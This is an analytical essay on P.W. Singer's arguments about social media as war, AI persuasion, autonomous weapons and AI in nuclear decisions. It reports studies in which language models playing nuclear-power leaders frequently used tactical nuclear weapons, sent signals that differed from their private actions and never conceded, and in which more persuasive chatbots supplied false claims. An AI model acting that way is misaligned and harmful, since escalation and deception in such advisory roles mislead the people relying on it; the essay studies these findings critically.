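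The declaration of victory was also premature. Hot Air's *Stop saying Ukraine is winning the information war* (2022) cited reports of warm feeling for Russia in India and of pro-Russian TikTok accounts in Malay and Indonesian. RAND's *Ukrainian Resistance to Russian Disinformation* judged that Ukraine's efforts at home were largely successful but that Russian stories aimed at communities near the front were harder to counter. Singer conceded that state control of the media made Russia a different case, and that many Russians at first did not know they were at war. Ukraine could therefore hardly reach the Russian public, who he thought might matter most for ending the war.

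Singer and Brooking were paying more attention to physical power by December 2023, when they wrote about Gaza for *Foreign Affairs*. They described how a stronger side that is losing the argument online can take its opponent offline. Israel struck phone towers and cut off electricity to internet providers, and by the end of October internet traffic in Gaza had fallen by 80 percent. In the first month Israel also sent Meta, TikTok, X, Google and others roughly 9,500 requests to remove posts, and the companies complied with 94 percent of them. These removals support the book's claim that platforms set the rules, and the outages mean that a clever message may matter less than control of the phone network.

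### Who saw the Russian posts in 2016?

A post can help win a war or an election only if people see it, it changes what they think or do, and that change affects the outcome. *LikeWar* gives plenty of evidence that people saw posts, but views and shares are weak evidence that those posts changed what people thought or did, or affected the outcome.

The Russian campaign in the 2016 US election shows how large the gap can be. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimate that at least 32 million American users may have had posts from the Russian accounts in their feeds. They surveyed 1,496 users more than once during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans,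 who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Their study covers only Twitter, and users may not have read the posts that appeared in their feeds. Exposure was not randomly assigned, and so few people were heavily exposed that the study could easily have missed an effect on them. It also did not test the effect of Russia's theft and release of Democratic emails. But it is strong evidence against inferring millions of changed minds from millions of exposures.

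### Can AI change people's minds?

A conversation with a language model can change people's political opinions more than a written message can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points relative to a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

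Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. Powerful persuasion is therefore open to groups without much money, as Singer and Brooking feared in *LikeWar*. But the results undercut the book on personalization, which made MADCOMs sound so menacing. It added less than half a point on average.

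People were persuaded mostly by information. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Some of the claims it supplied were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The five features in *LikeWar* may therefore be a good guide to what people share but not to what changes their minds.

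These figures probably overstate what a campaign could do. The participants were paid, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes, whereas most people scroll past a political post in seconds. AI also did not always beat ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports no evidence that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people better than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points, but better training could add more.

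### Is it war?

Publishers Weekly called *LikeWar* an "overwrought jeremiad" and found that its wide-ranging survey did not really support the idea of online information as a weapon. The book does group jihadists, Chicago gangs, Russian trolls and a reality television couple together. Military readers have been kinder. Swaney's (2019) review from the National Defense University called it a "thematic and insightful overview," and the US Army and Navy put the book on their reading lists.

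Singer and Brooking argue that war and politics have become entangled because the same methods now win attention in both. On this view, a contest for attention can be part of a war even if no one fires a shot. They have also become more modest about what such contests can do. In 2018 they wondered whether events online could "eliminate the need for battle entirely." In 2023 they wrote that information battles "will not replace the traditional practices of war," though these battles were becoming central to war. The evidence fits the later position much better, though even "central" overstates the role of information battles in Mosul.

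The book's vocabulary also creates a problem. LikeWar calls ordinary users "combatants" and says that people who knowingly spread foreign disinformation are aiding the enemy. Anyone acting on that would have to separate people who know a story is false from people who believe it. Eady and colleagues found that Russian posts mostly reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they already followed.

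## How does Singer think AI could lead to war?

Singer thinks AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, because it feeds an arms race, misleads leaders about their rivals and leaves them less time to think. He does not expect AI to start one by itself. His argument builds on his view, held for at least ten years, that armies will use autonomous weapons whatever diplomats decide and that people must answer for the results.

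### Who answers for an autonomous weapon?

Diplomats have discussed a ban on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. During one round of talks, Singer and Cole argued in *Humans Can't Escape Killer Robots, but Humans Can Be Held Accountable* (VICE News, 2016) that an outright ban was hard to imagine. They noted that at least 30 countries already had guns and missiles that could shoot down incoming rockets on their own, and that a person had almost no time to veto the shot. Much of the technology also came from business. Companies worldwide were spending $650 billion a year on research and development, compared with $12.7 billion in the Pentagon's science and technology budget, and many wanted machines that worked without a person in control.

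This is a good reason to expect autonomy to spread, but a weaker reason to give up on a ban. Civilian industry also makes chlorine and lasers, yet governments have agreed to ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to police, because a drone that picks its own targets may differ from a piloted one only in its software.

Singer would hold the people who "design, buy, and use" AI weapons responsible for what the weapons do. In *Humans Must Be Held Responsible for Decisions AI Weapons Make* (2024), an interview with the Japanese newspaper *The Asahi Shimbun*, he said AI raises a moral question that earlier weapons did not, about what the machine should be allowed to do and what only a human should do. He calls this question "machine permissibility."

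He applied this to real weapons a few weeks later, in Defense One's *The AI revolution is already here* (2024). His examples included Ukraine's Saker Scout, a drone meant to hunt on its own where Russian jamming cuts the link to a pilot, and Lavender, Israeli software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas. Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000 people with an error rate of 10 percent, which would mean roughly 3,700 mistakes. Singer argues that people chose to tolerate that error rate and set the number of civilian deaths they would accept in a strike. He wants designers and users, including America's allies and the companies it works with, to be responsible "both politically and legally."

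Existing law may not deliver that. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it, so most commanders would escape liability for what a robot did. The robot's programmer might not have foreseen the act. Both Singer and Human Rights Watch can be right, because he is describing who ought to be held responsible and it is describing who could be convicted. Governments would need a new rule to close the gap, such as making the manufacturer pay regardless of intent. Singer doesn't propose one in either article or explain how to divide the blame among designer, buyer and user.

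Software could at least make the facts easier to establish. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department school in Hawaii, argues that an AI system can keep a detailed record of the information behind a decision, whereas a frightened soldier has only memory. It adds that having a record is not the same as having a person who must answer for the outcome.

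Experts also disagree about whether such weapons are already here. Singer wrote in 2024 that armies had let robots destroy targets on their own, while Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thought fully autonomous lethal weapons were still a fairly remote possibility. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself is much less alarming than a drone that hunts people. In *The future of war*, Singer and Tavberidze (2026) discuss a Ukrainian attack at Lyptsi in which robots took a Russian trench and no soldier crossed the line. But an operator can steer every robot in such an attack from a distance, so Lyptsi is not necessarily an example of autonomy. Singer compares the war in Ukraine to the Spanish Civil War, where armies combined existing tanks, aircraft and radios.

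### Why leaders would keep the launch decision

Singer made his fullest argument about AI and nuclear weapons in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He begins with technical obstacles. An enemy could try to fool an AI system by manipulating its inputs, and engineers have found it very hard to make systems that resist this. There is also no training data on how to fight a nuclear war. He also cites Congress's call for keeping a human in the loop in its defense act for 2025, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's agreement in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

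Singer concedes that technology may improve and that governments can ignore laws, so his main argument is political. Leaders rarely doubt their own judgment, and he thinks they would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. In a democracy, proposing to give a machine that power would end a leader's career. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

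He adds that armed forces don't need AI for this job. His example is the 2026 war between Iran and the United States, in which all sides used AI to track and choose targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, about one every four minutes. Iran used AI to help target tankers and American helicopters, and US drones waited overhead to catch hidden launchers when they fired. Singer compares this search to finding a needle in a moving haystack, whereas a nuclear weapon only has to burn the haystack. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not show how two nuclear powers would use AI against each other in a crisis.

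The political argument is convincing only on whether a president would sign away the decision. Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI proposals that the Chinese military published, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, but a government would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

### The King's College London simulations

Singer contrasts his view with a widely reported study from King's College London in which, as he puts it, language models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time." In that study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions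 ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the rival could not tell that this was an accident.

In 95 percent of the games, both sides at least sent nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out war was much rarer: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. No model made even a small concession, although eight of the options were concessions or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of its open-ended games.

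These results show that a model can look cautious in one test and act aggressively in another. They are little evidence of how often a real crisis would go nuclear, because there were only 21 games, all of them produced a winner, and Payne notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Singer is also right that the study assumes the step he thinks leaders would refuse to take.

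### Advice and warning without delegation

Singer says leaders would not "blindly follow" a machine's advice against their own judgment. Advice that shapes their judgment is a harder case. Suppose a president's staff use a model to summarize intelligence and draft three options, and the president picks one. Nobody has delegated the decision to the model, but it has influenced what the president knows and can choose from. Singer himself wrote in Defense One in 2024 that dilemmas arise even when AI "merely provides options to a human commander."

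The recommendation would depend partly on which model the staff used. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in many versions, asking each question five times with the options in random order. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the prompts. A multiple-choice test differs from a staff meeting, but a planner who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a different answer.

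In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay expects AI to change how people think about escalation. He supplied a model with doctrine, historical cases and material from war games, and ran it hundreds of times. In his simulations, countries tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, not when the state itself was collapsing, and the strikes were usually limited. He wants leaders to use such work to examine their assumptions. It could also persuade some of them that a limited nuclear war is manageable, a possible route to war that Singer does not discuss.

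AI in warning systems could also lead to war. Messmer thinks it could spot an attack sooner and so give leaders more time, but could also report attacks that are not happening. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because a real attack would have been larger and the system was new. Such doubt is reasonable because surprise attacks are rare. If the chance of one on a given day is one in a million, and a system that never misses a real attack gives a false alarm one day in 10,000, then an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. An officer who trusts the software more than Petrov trusted his could pass a false alarm to a leader who then decides to launch, even if that decision is left entirely to humans.

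### Arms racing, and what the ship and warhead numbers show

Singer thinks AI raises the risk of war first by making an arms race more frightening. He compares it with two older races. Between 1908 and 1912, Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany launched 17, or 59 percent as many, yet Germany fought the British fleet to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has about 600 nuclear warheads to America's 3,700, or 16 percent as many, and still deters the United States. Singer argues in AI Frontiers that no leader would tolerate being that far behind in AI, because leaders believe a small lead could become total and permanent.

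The numbers are evidence that a weaker side could stay in earlier races, but not that it could do so in AI. China can manage with 16 percent because only a few warheads need to survive to deter an attack. If an American first strike destroyed nine in ten Chinese warheads, about 60 would remain, enough to devastate many cities. The ratio matters more for battleships because they fight each other. Nobody can say what 59 percent of a rival's AI would be, and Singer argues that AI strength is very hard to measure.

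A country that trails in AI still has its nuclear weapons, and it would have reason to panic if AI helped its rival find its submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. Singer has written about Chinese efforts to make the ocean "transparent" with undersea sensors, which would matter more here than the number of ships.

Singer's claim is mainly about fear, and he has some evidence for that part. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, American commentators called it a "Sputnik moment." But R1 also showed a follower catching up, which makes a permanent lead less plausible. It is unclear from history whether such fear leads to war. A naval race preceded the First World War, but the much larger nuclear race of the Cold War ended without a world war.

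### Misperception and the fog of war

Singer also worries that AI will mislead the people who use it. Armed forces are learning to deceive each other's AI systems, and fake images have already fooled heads of state. Software makes mistakes even when no enemy is interfering, and data from counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan is a poor guide to today's wars.

Singer had been writing about deception for a year by then. In June 2025, New America published his report *The Future of Deception in War*, which draws lessons from Ukraine. That September, he argued in *The Washington Post* that wars of deception were becoming the norm and that America was not ready for them. In November, he wrote that China's war planners see AI as "just another thing to deceive."

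That same September, Singer and Cole attacked the promise that AI will lift the "fog of war," the confusion commanders face in battle. They compared its believers to the enthusiasts of the 1990s who thought new technology would solve the historic problems of combat, and said these believers ignore both the flaws in AI systems and adversaries' efforts to exploit them. The failure of networked weapons in *Ghost Fleet* carries much the same warning.

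Singer thinks overconfident people are a greater danger than faulty software. Before 1914, many leaders wrongly believed that railroads and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker. In the 1950s, Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but neither existed. These cases show that leaders misjudge new weapons, but none involved AI. AI could also correct some errors by giving leaders better intelligence.

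Singer warns that nobody knows what will happen when two military AI systems first meet. He uses the King's College games mainly as an example of misplaced fear, but they better support this warning. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on a nuclear threat as weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its rival's false alarms might hide a real strike, but still predicted that none would come.

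### Do hypersonic gliders cut decision time?

The third danger is that leaders will have less time to decide how to respond to an attack. A hypersonic glider rides a rocket to the edge of space and then glides to its target at great speed. Singer's examples are Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. He writes in AI Frontiers that they are not much faster than ballistic missiles but can steer around sensors, so defenders see them later. Leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, and he says a glider cuts this to less than 10 minutes.

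The older figure is reasonable for missiles from another continent. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) gives a flight time of about 35 minutes for a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometers, and detecting the missile and informing the leader takes up some of that time.

Singer's claim about gliders is too broad. Cameron Tracy and David Wright modeled glider flight in *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2020) and found that, over intercontinental distances, gliders take longer to arrive than ballistic missiles flown on a low, flat path. They also found that existing satellites can see gliders for most of the way. The rocket that launches a glider is as bright as any other, so a country with good warning satellites learns of the launch about as early as it would for a ballistic missile.

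Ground radar, by contrast, cannot detect objects below the horizon. A glider 40 kilometers up comes into view about 700 kilometers away, and at 5 kilometers a second it covers that distance in less than two and a half minutes. A ballistic warhead that climbs above 1,000 kilometers can come into view around ten minutes before it lands. Singer's figure of single-digit minutes is therefore realistic for a country without good satellites, or for leaders who insist on waiting for radar to confirm the attack.

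Very short warning times are also much older than AI. Since the Cold War, a submarine near a country's coast has been able to hit the capital in roughly 10 to 15 minutes, or less if the missile flies a flatter path. DARPA was testing gliders by 2010, well before today's AI, and Singer gives no evidence that AI makes them dangerous. A better reason to worry is that leaders may not know what a glider carries or where it is going. The United States designed Dark Eagle to carry only a conventional warhead, but a government with a few minutes to respond might assume the warhead is nuclear.

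### Perimeter and the pressure to delegate

Short warning times also give leaders a reason to do what Singer says they never would. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s because its leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order a counterattack. By most accounts, Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service.

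Perimeter does not refute Singer, because it is not known to use AI, people apparently still take the last step, and Soviet planners reportedly rejected a fully automatic version. But they reportedly did consider one, while Singer says that giving up the launch decision is something Biden and Xi "would never have considered anyway." A leader might also want an automatic system to frighten an enemy. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they leave people less control.

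Singer would rather have governments regulate hypersonic weapons, improve defenses and teach leaders about AI than pursue "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Limits on hypersonic gliders would help most where satellite warning is poor, but submarines could still strike within minutes. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may be worth more than he allows, especially if he is right that decision time is shrinking. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a promise in some form, all except Israel and North Korea.
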